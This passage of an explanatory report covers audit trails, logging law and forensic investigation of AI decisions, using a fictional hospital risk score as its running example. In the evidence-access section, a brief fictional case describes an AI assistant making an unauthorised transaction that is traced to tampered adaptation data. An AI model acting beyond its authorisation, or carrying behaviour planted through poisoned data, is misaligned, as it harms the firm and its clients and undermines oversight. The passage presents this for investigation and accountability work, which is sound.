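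The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to control them. It therefore has no specific provisions for a language model that drafts reasons for refusing a loan or an agent that moves money, although an investigator may find these much harder to explain than a traditional credit score.

### Three systems on five scales

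The table compares a system that recommends whether to grant a benefit, the fictional hospital model, and live face recognition that police use in public places. The Canadian and IEEE levels are judgements, because both depend on an assessment of the particular system. The entries for EASA and SR 26-2 are analogies, since neither covers any of the three systems.

| Scheme | Benefits recommender | Hospital model | Live face recognition by police |
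|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Level II or III, if a federal department uses it | Outside the directive unless a federal department runs the hospital | Level III or IV for a federal department; national security systems are outside |
| IEEE 7001, for investigators | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk, as a listed use | High-risk, probably as a medical device | Banned with narrow exceptions; high-risk where allowed |
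| EASA, by analogy | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| SR 26-2, by analogy | Important if most claims pass through it | Less important in a trial on one ward | Important because of its purpose |

The IEEE levels in the table are based on the vacuum cleaner example. If a cleaning robot in a hospital needs Level 3, a system that affects a patient's treatment or a family's income should also record its reasons. Live face recognition may scan thousands of people for every one it causes to be stopped by mistake, so investigators would need tools to search the log.

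EASA's scale puts all three systems at the bottom because a person makes the final decision in each case. The EU Act instead bans most uses of one and treats the other two as high-risk. The schemes differ because EASA is mainly concerned with how a trained crew and a machine can work together safely, while the EU lawmakers were also concerned with people who never chose to deal with the system. The EU's approach is the better starting point for audits after harm, because the nurse's formal authority at 03:14 did not protect the patient.

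Unlike the others, SR 26-2 defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, chiefly to the bank. A model that handles a few hundred small loans could matter little to a large bank but still determine whether a particular family keeps its home. Similarly, a trial on one ward exposes few patients, but each of them faces the same danger as they would if the system were used across the hospital.

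The schemes also differ in whether they cover ordinary rule-based software. Michigan's fraud system followed written rules, and the Canadian directive would cover a federal system of that kind because inferring dishonesty involves judgement. The EU Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The Canadian approach is better on this point, because a system excluded from the other two schemes could again lead to false accusations against tens of thousands of people.

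More explanation cannot always make a use of AI acceptable. With live face recognition, even a perfect account of why the software matched a face would not remove the objection to scanning everyone else in the street. The EU Act allows police to use live face recognition in public places only for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need prior authorisation from a court or independent authority. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police.

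### What fuller explanation is worth

An illustrative calculation shows why it can make sense to require more explanation when the stakes are higher. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and 1 in 10,000 causes harm. That makes 10 harms. Suppose also that fuller explanation would prevent, or correctly settle, 20% of them, or two a year. Its annual value is then:

decisions × harm rate × share prevented or settled × loss per harm

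| | Serious harm | Minor harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per harm | €200,000 | €5,000 |
| Annual value of fuller explanation | €400,000 | €10,000 |
| Value per decision | €4.00 | €0.10 |
| Value per harmful case | €40,000 | €1,000 |

If the fuller explanation costs €100,000 a year, it is well worth the money in the first case but not in the second. It breaks even when the loss per harm is €50,000. Below that, the money would do more good elsewhere, perhaps on better testing.

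The last two rows reflect different ways an organisation can pay for explanation. If it prepares a full explanation of every decision, it can spend at most €4 on each, even when the harm is serious. If it keeps good records of every decision and pays for a full explanation only after a harm, it can spend up to €40,000 on each of the 10 cases, minus the cost of the records. That is enough for several weeks of an expert's time. At least for investigation, then, keeping records of everything and explaining selectively is the better choice on this calculation. Refused applicants may still need reasons to discover that something went wrong.

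The 20% figure is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 5%, the serious case is worth only €100,000 a year. The calculation also counts a correctly settled harm as a prevented one. An explanation that prevents a €200,000 injury makes society better off by about that amount, but one that shows the vendor should pay the patient €200,000 leads to a transfer between them. Society still gains from fairness, lower legal costs and a reason for vendors to take more care, but that gain could be much smaller or larger than €200,000.

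### Where the calculation falls short

People do not usually have to show that a right's benefits outweigh its burdens. In the United States, a lender that refuses consumer credit must give the principal reasons, regardless of how much the refusal harmed the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement* explains why this matters.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that one purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination. They would fail at this if a lender could refuse someone a loan because of their race and give a harmless reason instead, even if the applicant soon found a similar loan elsewhere and lost only €50.

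This objection is right about the minimum, because anyone whom a system refuses or accuses should get the true main reasons, whatever the sum at stake. Above that minimum, somebody still has to decide whether weeks of expert analysis are worth paying for. Cost-benefit reasoning is more acceptable there because it affects only how deep the investigation goes, not whether the person gets an answer.

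Another problem is that organisations estimate the risk before they know what will go wrong. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than an estimated 1 in 10,000, fuller explanation of the minor harms is worth €100,000 a year, not €10,000. Estimates can be much further off. Reviewers in Michigan reversed most of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, so an official who had assumed one error in 10,000 would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

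Canada's questionnaire makes this problem worse because the government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its system can therefore end up with a lower level than one that has looked carefully and found problems. The directive requires regular reviews of the assessment, which may correct this later, but the decisions made in the meantime will have had weaker safeguards. It would be safer to give an unknown answer the highest score until the department finds out.

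Small harms can also add up. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a year and wrongly charges one person in 100 an extra €50. Fuller explanation that prevented or settled 20% of these errors would be worth €0.10 per decision, as in the minor case above, but €1 million a year in total. Few people would hire a lawyer over €50, so individual complaints may never reveal the fault. The useful explanation here is a single account of the pattern, which may cost little more for 100,000 people than for one. A scheme based only on the severity of each decision would miss this. SR 26-2 is more likely to catch it because its measure of exposure grows with portfolio size.

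Two systems that could cause the same harm can differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. An investigator might work through a short list of rules in an afternoon but spend months on a large neural network without reaching a firm answer. Staff are also less likely to catch errors in an opaque system, so opacity can make harm more likely as well as harder to investigate. Canada's questionnaire asks about explainability, but all the algorithm questions together carry only 15 of the 169 points. SR 26-2 counts complexity as part of a model's inherent risk, while the EU's list of high-risk uses does not take it into account.

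The severity of the possible harm should probably determine which questions an organisation must be able to answer afterwards, such as whether the true lactate value would have triggered an alert. The more opaque the system is, the more the organisation must do in advance to be able to answer them, whether by keeping more detailed records, testing more thoroughly or choosing a simpler model. If it cannot do enough for a system that could kill someone, that is a reason not to use the system for that purpose.

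## What the audit trail must record

A sufficient audit trail for a predictive model contains at least ten items, each of which lets an auditor answer a question that the others do not. The table gives the full record for the fictional hospital case, with the version numbers, measurement times and screen display added here.

| Item | Entry in the hospital's record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
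|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:12 | Did the software score the patient before the lactate result arrived? |
| Versions | Software 5.2, model 2.1 | Had an update changed how the system scores patients? |
| Settings | Alert at 0.40; replace missing lactate with 1.0 | Did the settings match those the hospital had approved? |
| Inputs as received | Heart rate 118 and breathing rate 24, both measured at 03:10; lactate test pending | Did the system receive correct and recent measurements? |
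| Filled-in values | Lactate 1.0, supplied by the software | Did anyone measure this value? |
| Output | Score 0.30, no alert | Was the score too low for an alert, or did an alert fail to reach staff? |
| Screen | "Risk 0.30", lactate displayed as 1.0 without a warning | Could the nurse have noticed the problem? |
| Human action | Nurse accepted the result at 03:14 | Did a person respond to the score, and when? |
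| Later corrections | Lactate 4.1 arrived at 03:40; no new score | Did staff get a second chance to catch the error? |
| Outcome | Patient later came to harm; reference to the clinical notes | Do other patients with similar records come to harm too? |

In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list for hospitals that want to review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications. Ward staff record the clinical facts, the tool, its output and how they responded. Investigators later add the version, the logs and the source of the data. The list also includes the "expected safe output", which is what the system should have produced. For the hospital, that might be a message that the software could not score the patient without a lactate result. Recording this requires reviewers to state the standard they are using when they call a score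 wrong.

### How an incomplete record misleads

The times help only if the clocks agree, and the scoring software and the laboratory probably run on different computers. If the laboratory's clock was half an hour fast, the lactate result was available at 03:10, two minutes before the score, and investigators should look for a failed data transfer.

The record needs to include the version of the surrounding software as well as that of the model, because the rule for missing tests is in that software and a vendor could change it without changing the model. Software updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that 44.9% had received new software versions.

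The software should copy the inputs into the record exactly as it received them. A link to the patient's notes is not enough, since staff may correct the notes later. The software should also log each correction as a separate entry. If it had overwritten the lactate value of 1.0 with 4.1 at 03:40, the log would show a high lactate value beside a low score, and investigators would suspect that the model gave lactate too little weight.

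The log may differ from what the nurse saw. In this record, the software logged the lactate value as filled in but displayed it as an ordinary 1.0. An investigator who had only the log might assume the nurse saw a warning and blame them for accepting the score. To prevent this, the hospital can store the displayed values and the version of the screen layout, then rebuild the display if needed, without keeping a screenshot of every score.

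The entry for 03:14 shows that the nurse accepted the score, but not how carefully the nurse considered it or whether they had the authority to do anything else. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, when they should step in, whom they should alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A hospital could also ask nurses to give a reason whenever they accept a score, but with hundreds of scores a day, they would soon type the same word each time. Asking only when the software has filled in a value would probably produce better answers.

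### What one flag reveals

Suppose the hospital's log had held only "lactate 1.0, score 0.30". An investigator who compared this with the laboratory's result of 4.1 at 03:40 could easily conclude that the patient's lactate had quadrupled in 28 minutes. The harm would then look like a sudden deterioration that no software could have predicted. The laboratory's records would show only one lactate test that night, but someone would need a reason to check them.

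A log that reads "lactate 1.0, filled in, no result received; score 0.30" prevents this mistake. The flag takes up only a few bytes, and it lets the hospital search for other patients whom the software scored on an assumed value. If the hospital makes 500 scores a day and one in ten lacks a lactate result, about 18,000 scores a year will use an assumed value. Without the flag, they would look the same as scores for patients whose lactate was measured at 1.0.

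To find out how much the filled-in value lowered the score, investigators have to rerun the model with 4.1, and they need most of the other items in the table to do that.

Mui and colleagues recommend completing a review even when logs or version numbers are missing, and treating the gap as a weakness that may need correcting. To try out their scheme for classifying failures, Mui and a colleague, Sanjay Basu, independently classified five illustrative medication cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. In one case, an AI system accepted a pill bottle as evidence that a patient took methotrexate every day, although confusing daily and weekly doses of this drug is a well-known danger. The patient's medication history had not transferred completely, so the proposed remedies included a warning about incomplete outside records.

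These cases came with full prompts and outputs, so the agreement is weak evidence of how reviewers would do without them. In the hospital case, reviewers with no flag would see a low score for a very sick patient and might reasonably classify the failure as a weak model. They would then ask the vendor to retrain it, leaving the rule for missing tests in place. Reviewing a poorly recorded case is still better than ignoring it, but the hospital should put less trust in the resulting repair.

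### What the records cost to keep

For a system like the hospital's, storage costs almost nothing. Suppose each decision's record takes up 4 kilobytes, or roughly 4,000 characters of plain text:

500 decisions a day × 4 kilobytes × 365 days = 730,000 kilobytes, or about 730 megabytes a year

Ten years of records would take up 7.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave out the flag or the version number.

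Images take more storage. If the system read 500 scans a day at 100 megabytes each, copying them all would take about 18 terabytes a year. The hospital could instead record a reference to each scan, as long as its image archive preserves the version that the system analysed. The audit trail for an AI agent must also record its tools and intermediate steps, and these records can also be much larger.

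Most of the cost comes from connecting the scoring software to the laboratory system and the clinical notes, and from paying people to check that the logs work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging, also notes that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. It acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A hospital should therefore expect to add fields after its first few investigations. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal gaps in the records before a patient is hurt.

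### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. This doesn't mean that anyone has to keep the logs for that long. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
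2. helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
3. helping the deployer monitor the system in use

None of these purposes includes explaining a decision to the person it harmed. The first might still cover the hospital's missing lactate result, because scoring a sick patient on a normal value can put them at risk. But for most systems the Act doesn't specify whether the log must contain inputs, outputs, thresholds or versions. It requires a degree of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" and leaves the provider to work out what that means. A vendor might decide to log only crashes and error messages, which could leave the hospital with no record of what happened at 03:12, because the software did not crash.

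The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition that picks people out at a distance. The logs of these systems must record at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

If police wrongly stop someone after a match, these fields should show which image produced the match and who confirmed it. They don't include the similarity score, the threshold or the software version, so they might not reveal a threshold that was too low. The Act's minimum fields also cover only inputs that produced a match, so they would not include the image of a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise.

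The provider (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*) and the deployer (European Commission, *Article 26*) must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. The Act's ten-year retention period applies to the provider's technical documentation and does not cover logs.

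The words "under its control" matter when a vendor runs the software on its own servers. The hospital may then have no logs to keep, and the vendor might delete them after six months. The hospital can avoid this with a contract that requires the vendor to keep the logs longer, or by receiving a copy of each record as the system creates it.

Six months is probably enough for a hospital to begin its own investigation, but it may be far too short for a lawsuit. The EU's new product liability directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A family that first asks questions after eight months could find the true lactate result in the clinical notes but no remaining record of the 1.0. A provider or deployer that kept its logs for only six months could argue it met the minimum, but it would have trouble explaining why that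 period was "appropriate" for software whose errors can be fatal.

The July 2026 amendments add another uncertainty. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission can limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. It cannot limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to retain the logs it controls. But if the Commission relaxed Article 12 for medical devices, what those logs contained would depend on medical device law.

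### Two standards that fill in the details

Two technical standards are meant to specify what providers should log. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content, while the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects the requirements to the AI Act.

The international draft groups the events that should be logged by their source. Some arise in ordinary operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Others come from automated monitoring, such as signs of bias or inputs the system wasn't designed for, or from human intervention. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, log entries must include error codes, times, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user. They must also record how the system handled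 a failure, including any fallback it used and whether it notified the user.

A filled-in lactate value is a kind of fallback, so this requirement could expose the hospital's problem, but only if the software treats a missing test as a failure. If the vendor considers filling in 1.0 normal operation, there may be no error to log. A check for unusual inputs wouldn't help, because 1.0 is an ordinary lactate value. Vendors should log every substitution, whether or not they consider it an error.

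The European draft is more promising on this point because CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including, according to a note, an expected change that does not occur. A lactate result that fails to arrive fits this definition well, as does an alert that staff would have expected but never received. The definition doesn't require a provider to log every such event, but it makes it harder to argue that no event occurred at 03:12.

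The draft also links logging to levels of traceability. The provider identifies the hazardous situations its system could create, and their characteristics determine which additional logging requirements apply. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must ensure the logs are kept until someone can identify and attribute it. For a system whose errors could cause permanent injury, that could mean years rather than six months. This rule is much better for investigators than a fixed period, although providers will have to guess how long a harm might take to be discovered.

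The draft defines traceability too narrowly. For Article 12, it describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hospital's software would probably pass both tests if its specification says to replace a missing lactate result with 1.0. An investigator needs to know the value used, its source and its effect on the score, even when the software has broken no rule.

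As of December 2026, providers cannot yet rely on either standard to show that they comply with the Act. According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international version has been published or is about to be. However, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an undated listing on the standards site StandICT, lists it as a final draft. The European version of that standard is also a final draft, with publication planned for 14 June 2027.

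The other standard, prEN 18229-1, opened for comments on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that schedule, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin. Until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, complying with it will not create a legal presumption that providers have met the corresponding requirements.

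### Recording who was driving

Carmakers already have a more precise list of events to record. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads while the driver remains available to take over. It requires a data storage system that makes an entry when:

- the system switches on or off, including when the driver overrides it
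- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends
- the system starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk, for example because the driver hasn't responded
- the car detects a collision or triggers its separate crash recorder
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure

Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. Suppose a car hits a stationary van at 14:05. The record shows that the driver switched the system on at 13:50 and that the system never prompted the driver to take over. This could settle whether the human or the system was in control, which matters for liability and possibly for a criminal charge.

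The reasons recorded in the log mainly explain why control passed between the driver and the software. That did not happen in this crash, so the log doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. The camera may have missed the van, the software may have detected it and mistaken it for an overhead sign, or the brakes may have received the right command too late. The separate crash recorder adds details such as speed and braking in the last few seconds, but not how the software interpreted the scene. Investigators would also need the sensor data and the software's successive interpretations of it.

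An equally limited log in the hospital would show that the scoring software was running at 03:12 and that a nurse responded at 03:14. It would help investigators establish who made the final decision, but they would not learn that the lactate result was missing.

### What device reports leave out

When an AI medical device may have harmed someone in the United States, the manufacturer often has to report it to the FDA. These reports frequently lack basic facts. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023, drawn from a dataset of 823 AI devices, and compared them with reports on medical devices in general:

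| Missing fact | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The study gives the second figure for AI devices as 73%, but its own counts, 610 of 943 reports, come to 65%.

Reports on devices in general have similar gaps, with nine in ten omitting the location. In the AI sample, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the events, and most of the reports concern a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter. The percentages may therefore reflect a few manufacturers and their customers more than medical AI as a whole. Some manufacturers tried to find out more, but in one case the glucose meter's maker reported that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting.

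Even all four of these facts wouldn't reveal a filled-in lactate value. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), examined more directly whether reviewers could tell if AI had played a part. Of 429 reports, 108 (25.2%) described a problem potentially related to AI, and another 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to decide.

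Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes injuries reported after Acclarent added AI to its TruDi system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to reports to the FDA, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. The reports don't establish whether the AI contributed, and the FDA's reporting system isn't intended to determine causes. To find out, an investigator would need to know which software version calculated the position on the screen and how that position compared with the instrument's true one.

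Other countries' databases have similar problems. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that the level of detail varied between countries and between reports, and that device classifications had no codes for AI. Some events never reach a database. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of medical devices in general, which found that incomplete, inaccurate and late reporting had caused adverse events in the United States to be undercounted by at least 12,000.

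Better report forms would help, but they cannot recover facts the device never logged. If devices automatically attached the version, the inputs and any filled-in values to each report, manufacturers would depend less on the caller's memory and patience.

### Personal data in the records

Investigators want detailed records of every decision, but the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, which bars organisations from collecting more personal data than they need or keeping it longer than necessary. Much of the hospital's record is about the patient's health, and health data has additional protection. The entry for 03:14 also describes the nurse's work.

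Removing or altering personal details in the record can reduce the conflict. The patient's name is usually irrelevant to why the software returned 0.30, so removing it from the working copy does little to hinder an investigator. Other redactions can destroy evidence. Rounding times to the nearest hour makes a patient harder to identify, but it would also turn both 03:12 and 03:14 into 03:00 and hide the order of events. Removing age or ethnicity could prevent investigators from discovering that a model works badly for a particular group. Free text needs care too, since a nurse's comment may contain both a neighbour's name and the only explanation for a decision.

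The hospital can also replace the patient's name in the decision log with a code, and store the link between the code and the patient in a separate system with stricter access. Engineers can then look for patterns in the log without learning who anyone is. The log still contains personal data as long as someone can link the codes to patients.

The main drawback for investigators is that they need access to both systems, which may belong to different organisations. If someone deletes the link before investigators get access, they can no longer connect the score to the patient's outcome. According to VDE, the draft international standard allows outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. These conditions are sensible, but they could delay an expert the family has hired.

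Limited retention gives the strongest protection, because nobody can leak or misuse a record that no longer exists, but it also damages an investigation the most. A hospital might compromise by deleting most records after six months while keeping those of patients who came to harm and, for comparison, a random sample of those who recovered. If 40 patients with filled-in lactate values deteriorated, investigators need to know whether that was 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 5,000, and the sample would preserve much of that information. The hospital would also need a way to stop automatic deletion as soon as someone reports a possible harm.

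A log of how many seconds each nurse spends on a score could help an investigator discover that the ward was too busy for anyone to check properly, but a manager could also use it to rank nurses by speed. Restricting these entries to safety investigations would protect staff and might make them more willing to report mistakes.

How long to keep a record should depend partly on what other data the organisation already holds. Hospitals usually keep clinical notes for years, including the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and lactate result. Keeping a coded record of the score for as long as a patient can sue adds little to the privacy risk and could be decisive in an investigation. In live face recognition, by contrast, keeping images of everyone who walked past a camera would create a new record of where thousands of people had been, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with any crime.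 The Act requires input data to be recorded only for matches, which makes some errors impossible to investigate but is probably the right choice.

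## Preserving the evidence and rerunning the decision

Some evidence about an AI decision disappears within milliseconds, so investigators have to secure it before they start analysing. People who investigate computer crime usually follow an "order of volatility", collecting first whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems:

| | Evidence | What happens to it |
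|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips | New data may overwrite it within a single request |
| 2 | The full text given to a language model, including instructions and retrieved documents | Usually disappears with the request unless the system logs it |
| 3 | Messages on their way to and from tools | Lost unless someone was already capturing them |
| 4 | Main memory of the server | Recoverable in principle, but tools for reading AI software's data are poor |
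| 5 | Event logs | Usually recoverable if logging was on |
| 6 | The documents that the system searches | Change as people add and remove material |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory | Survive if the agent's software keeps them |
| 8 | The model's weights | Stable, but often only the provider has them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The most stable, but usually stays with the original developer |

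By the time anyone at the hospital links the patient's deterioration to the score, the first four no longer exist. The software held the substitute lactate value in memory for a fraction of a second at 03:12, and investigators know about it only because the log recorded it.

The hospital should first stop automatic deletion and copy the logs and settings. It should also ask the vendor to keep software 5.2 and model 2.1 exactly as they were. A well-meant repair can destroy evidence, for example if an engineer corrects the rule for missing tests before anyone has saved the old one.

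The order is only a starting point, because actual deletion dates matter more than typical ones. A model's weights can last for years, but if the vendor plans to replace model 2.1 on Friday without keeping a copy, saving the model is more urgent than copying a log that the hospital will keep for six months.

### Who can reach the evidence

The evidence that disappears fastest is often available only if somebody set up recording in advance, while the provider usually holds the longest-lasting evidence, which often explains the most. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, those first harmed by an incident are therefore often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it.

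An investigator's access to an AI system can be divided into three levels. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access includes the logs, instructions, searchable documents and tool records, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access includes only the inputs, outputs and response times. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as the weights without the training data.

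In their fictional case of the financial firm and the fraudulent product, the AI assistant eventually makes an unauthorised transaction, and three organisations investigate:

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | White-box | The behaviour is linked to tampered examples in the data used to adapt the model | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
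| Regulator | Black-box | A substitute model, built to imitate the assistant, shows systematic harmful behaviour, but the cause could lie in the model or its inputs | Low |

The firm can't identify the cause, but it can rule out the simplest explanation, that one bad document was enough. The regulator is worse off because it can't test the version of the model that caused the harm, which the provider has since updated.

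Even the provider's "high" confidence needs some caution. Methods for tracing behaviour to particular training examples are often approximate, and outsiders find them hard to repeat. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators, not automatic proof. The provider also has an interest in the outcome, although its finding here is more believable because it exposes a fault in its own product. If the provider had blamed the firm's documents instead, an independent expert should have repeated the tests on the same weights.

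How confident an investigator can be also depends on the question. If clients saved their conversations, even a regulator with no other access can establish what the assistant told them. The low confidence applies mainly to the regulator's explanation of why the assistant said it.

The hospital has grey-box access if the vendor does not share the model. It can read its own log, but it needs a copy of the model or the vendor's help to recompute the score.

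### Making alterations detectable

A saved log is useful only if investigators can tell whether anyone has changed it. The usual method relies on cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, which are short strings of characters calculated from the data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two records with the same one.

In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

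h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the function that calculates fingerprints, h(i−1) is the previous entry's fingerprint and record i is the new entry. The table shows the hospital's log with invented, shortened fingerprints. In the last column, someone has changed the first record to make it look as if a laboratory had measured the lactate value.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
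|---|---|---|
| 03:12, lactate missing, software supplied 1.0 | 7c1e | a905 |
| 03:12, score 0.30, no alert | 42bf | 1d38 |
| 03:14, nurse accepted | e6d0 | 9b72 |
| 03:40, lactate 4.1 arrived | 05aa | c4f1 |

Nobody touched the last three records, but their fingerprints have all changed because each calculation includes the one before.

The chain alone doesn't protect against the people who run the log. They could alter the first record, recalculate everything after it in well under a second, and present a consistent log. An outsider, such as a regulator, must therefore hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the hospital sent "05aa" to the regulator at 03:41 and its log now shows "c4f1" for the same entry, somebody has altered the log since then. The hospital can share the fingerprint without revealing the patient's data.

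An alteration made before the first copy leaves the hospital will go unnoticed, so hourly copies are much better than monthly ones. Outsiders also have to compare what they receive, because a dishonest operator could roll the log back, add different entries and show each version to a different person (Crosby and Wallach, 2009, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*). Publishing every fingerprint where everyone can see it would prevent this.

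Outside checking is hard in practice. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) found that the few existing protocols for comparing copies were not suited to near-term use, and that most proposed systems relied on auditors whom everyone had to trust blindly. A hospital can simplify this by sending its fingerprints to one regulator and one patient organisation, which are unlikely to help it conceal the same mistake.

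An earlier method by Schneier and Kelsey protects the log entries a machine made before an attacker took it over. This helps against outside attackers, but the operator of the log may itself be responsible for the harm. Crosby and Wallach's design suits audits better because it does not require trusting the operator.

### One entry among a million

To check an old entry in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach arrange the fingerprints in a tree instead. The computer fingerprints each record, then each pair of fingerprints, then each pair of the results, and so on until one fingerprint covers the whole log. The outsider keeps this last fingerprint, called the root.

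Suppose the log has a million entries and the family's expert wants to check one. The hospital supplies that entry and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level of the tree. The expert combines the entry's fingerprint with its neighbour's, then combines the result with the neighbour at the next level, and so on to the top. If the final result matches the outsider's copy, the entry is genuine. Each level has half as many fingerprints as the one below it, so a million entries need about 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the expert needs about 20 neighbouring fingerprints.

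For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof took up 3 kilobytes, while a chain might have required 800 megabytes. A hospital that makes 500 scores a day would need more than five years to reach a million, so speed hardly matters there. The more important benefit is privacy, because the expert can check one patient's record without seeing anyone else's. Each record should include some random characters, or someone could guess the contents of a neighbouring record and test the guess against its fingerprint.

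The tree can also help with the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. In one of Crosby and Wallach's examples, a company may delete all transactions under $4. Every branch of the tree carries the value of its largest transaction, so the company can prove that it deleted nothing worth $4 or more. A hospital could mark the records of patients who came to harm and later prove that it had deleted only unmarked ones.

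None of this stops someone from writing a false entry. If the hospital's software had recorded the lactate value as "1.0, measured", the chain would have preserved the error. The method also can't detect an event that the software never logged. Investigators can find some of these problems by comparing the log with records from another system. The laboratory's computer, for example, would show no lactate result before 03:40.

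### Rerunning the hospital's decision

Once the evidence is safe, investigators can rerun the decision. They need to do this on a separate computer so that the test doesn't send alerts to the ward or add entries to a real patient's notes.

1. **Restore the version.** They install software 5.2 and model 2.1, and check that the fingerprints of the files match those of the files in use that night.
2. **Restore the settings.** They set the alert level to 0.40 and the substitute for a missing lactate result to 1.0.
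3. **Load the inputs.** They enter a heart rate of 118, a breathing rate of 24 and no lactate result.
4. **Restore the state.** This means anything the software remembered from before 03:12, such as earlier scores. The fictional model remembers nothing, so this step is easy.
5. **Run the software.** It should fill in 1.0, as it did that night.
6. **Compare the results.** They check the score, the filled-in value and whether an alert went out.

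The rerun returns 0.30 and no alert, which confirms the record. If it had returned 0.36, the investigators would have had to look for a wrong version, a missing setting or an altered entry.

A match on one patient doesn't prove that the investigators have the right version, because model 2.2 might also return 0.30 for these values. They can rule out most such coincidences by recomputing all 500 scores from that day. If every score matches, they almost certainly have the right version.

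Auditors call this kind of check re-performance. Ren and colleagues rank it above an organisation's internal records but below confirmation from an independent outside source, such as a broker's statement of a trade.

The investigators then enter the true lactate value, 4.1, and leave everything else unchanged. The score rises to 0.55, which is above 0.40, so the software sends an alert. The filled-in value therefore accounts for the whole difference of 0.25 and for the missing alert. Searching systematically for changes that would have altered a decision is a separate method called counterfactual explanation.

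The rerun uses the true lactate value, which nobody at the hospital knew at 03:12, so even perfect software could not have returned 0.55 then. It could have warned the nurse that the score was unreliable, or produced a new score when the lactate result arrived at 03:40. The audit should also run the model with the patient's heart rate and breathing rate at 03:40, if anyone measured them. If the heart rate had fallen by then, the new score might have been lower than 0.55.

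The rerun also can't establish that an alert would have prevented the harm, because a doctor might have taken an hour to arrive or the illness might already have been untreatable. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean that the harm was bound to happen, because if the model is well calibrated, about 45 of every 100 patients with that score do not deteriorate.

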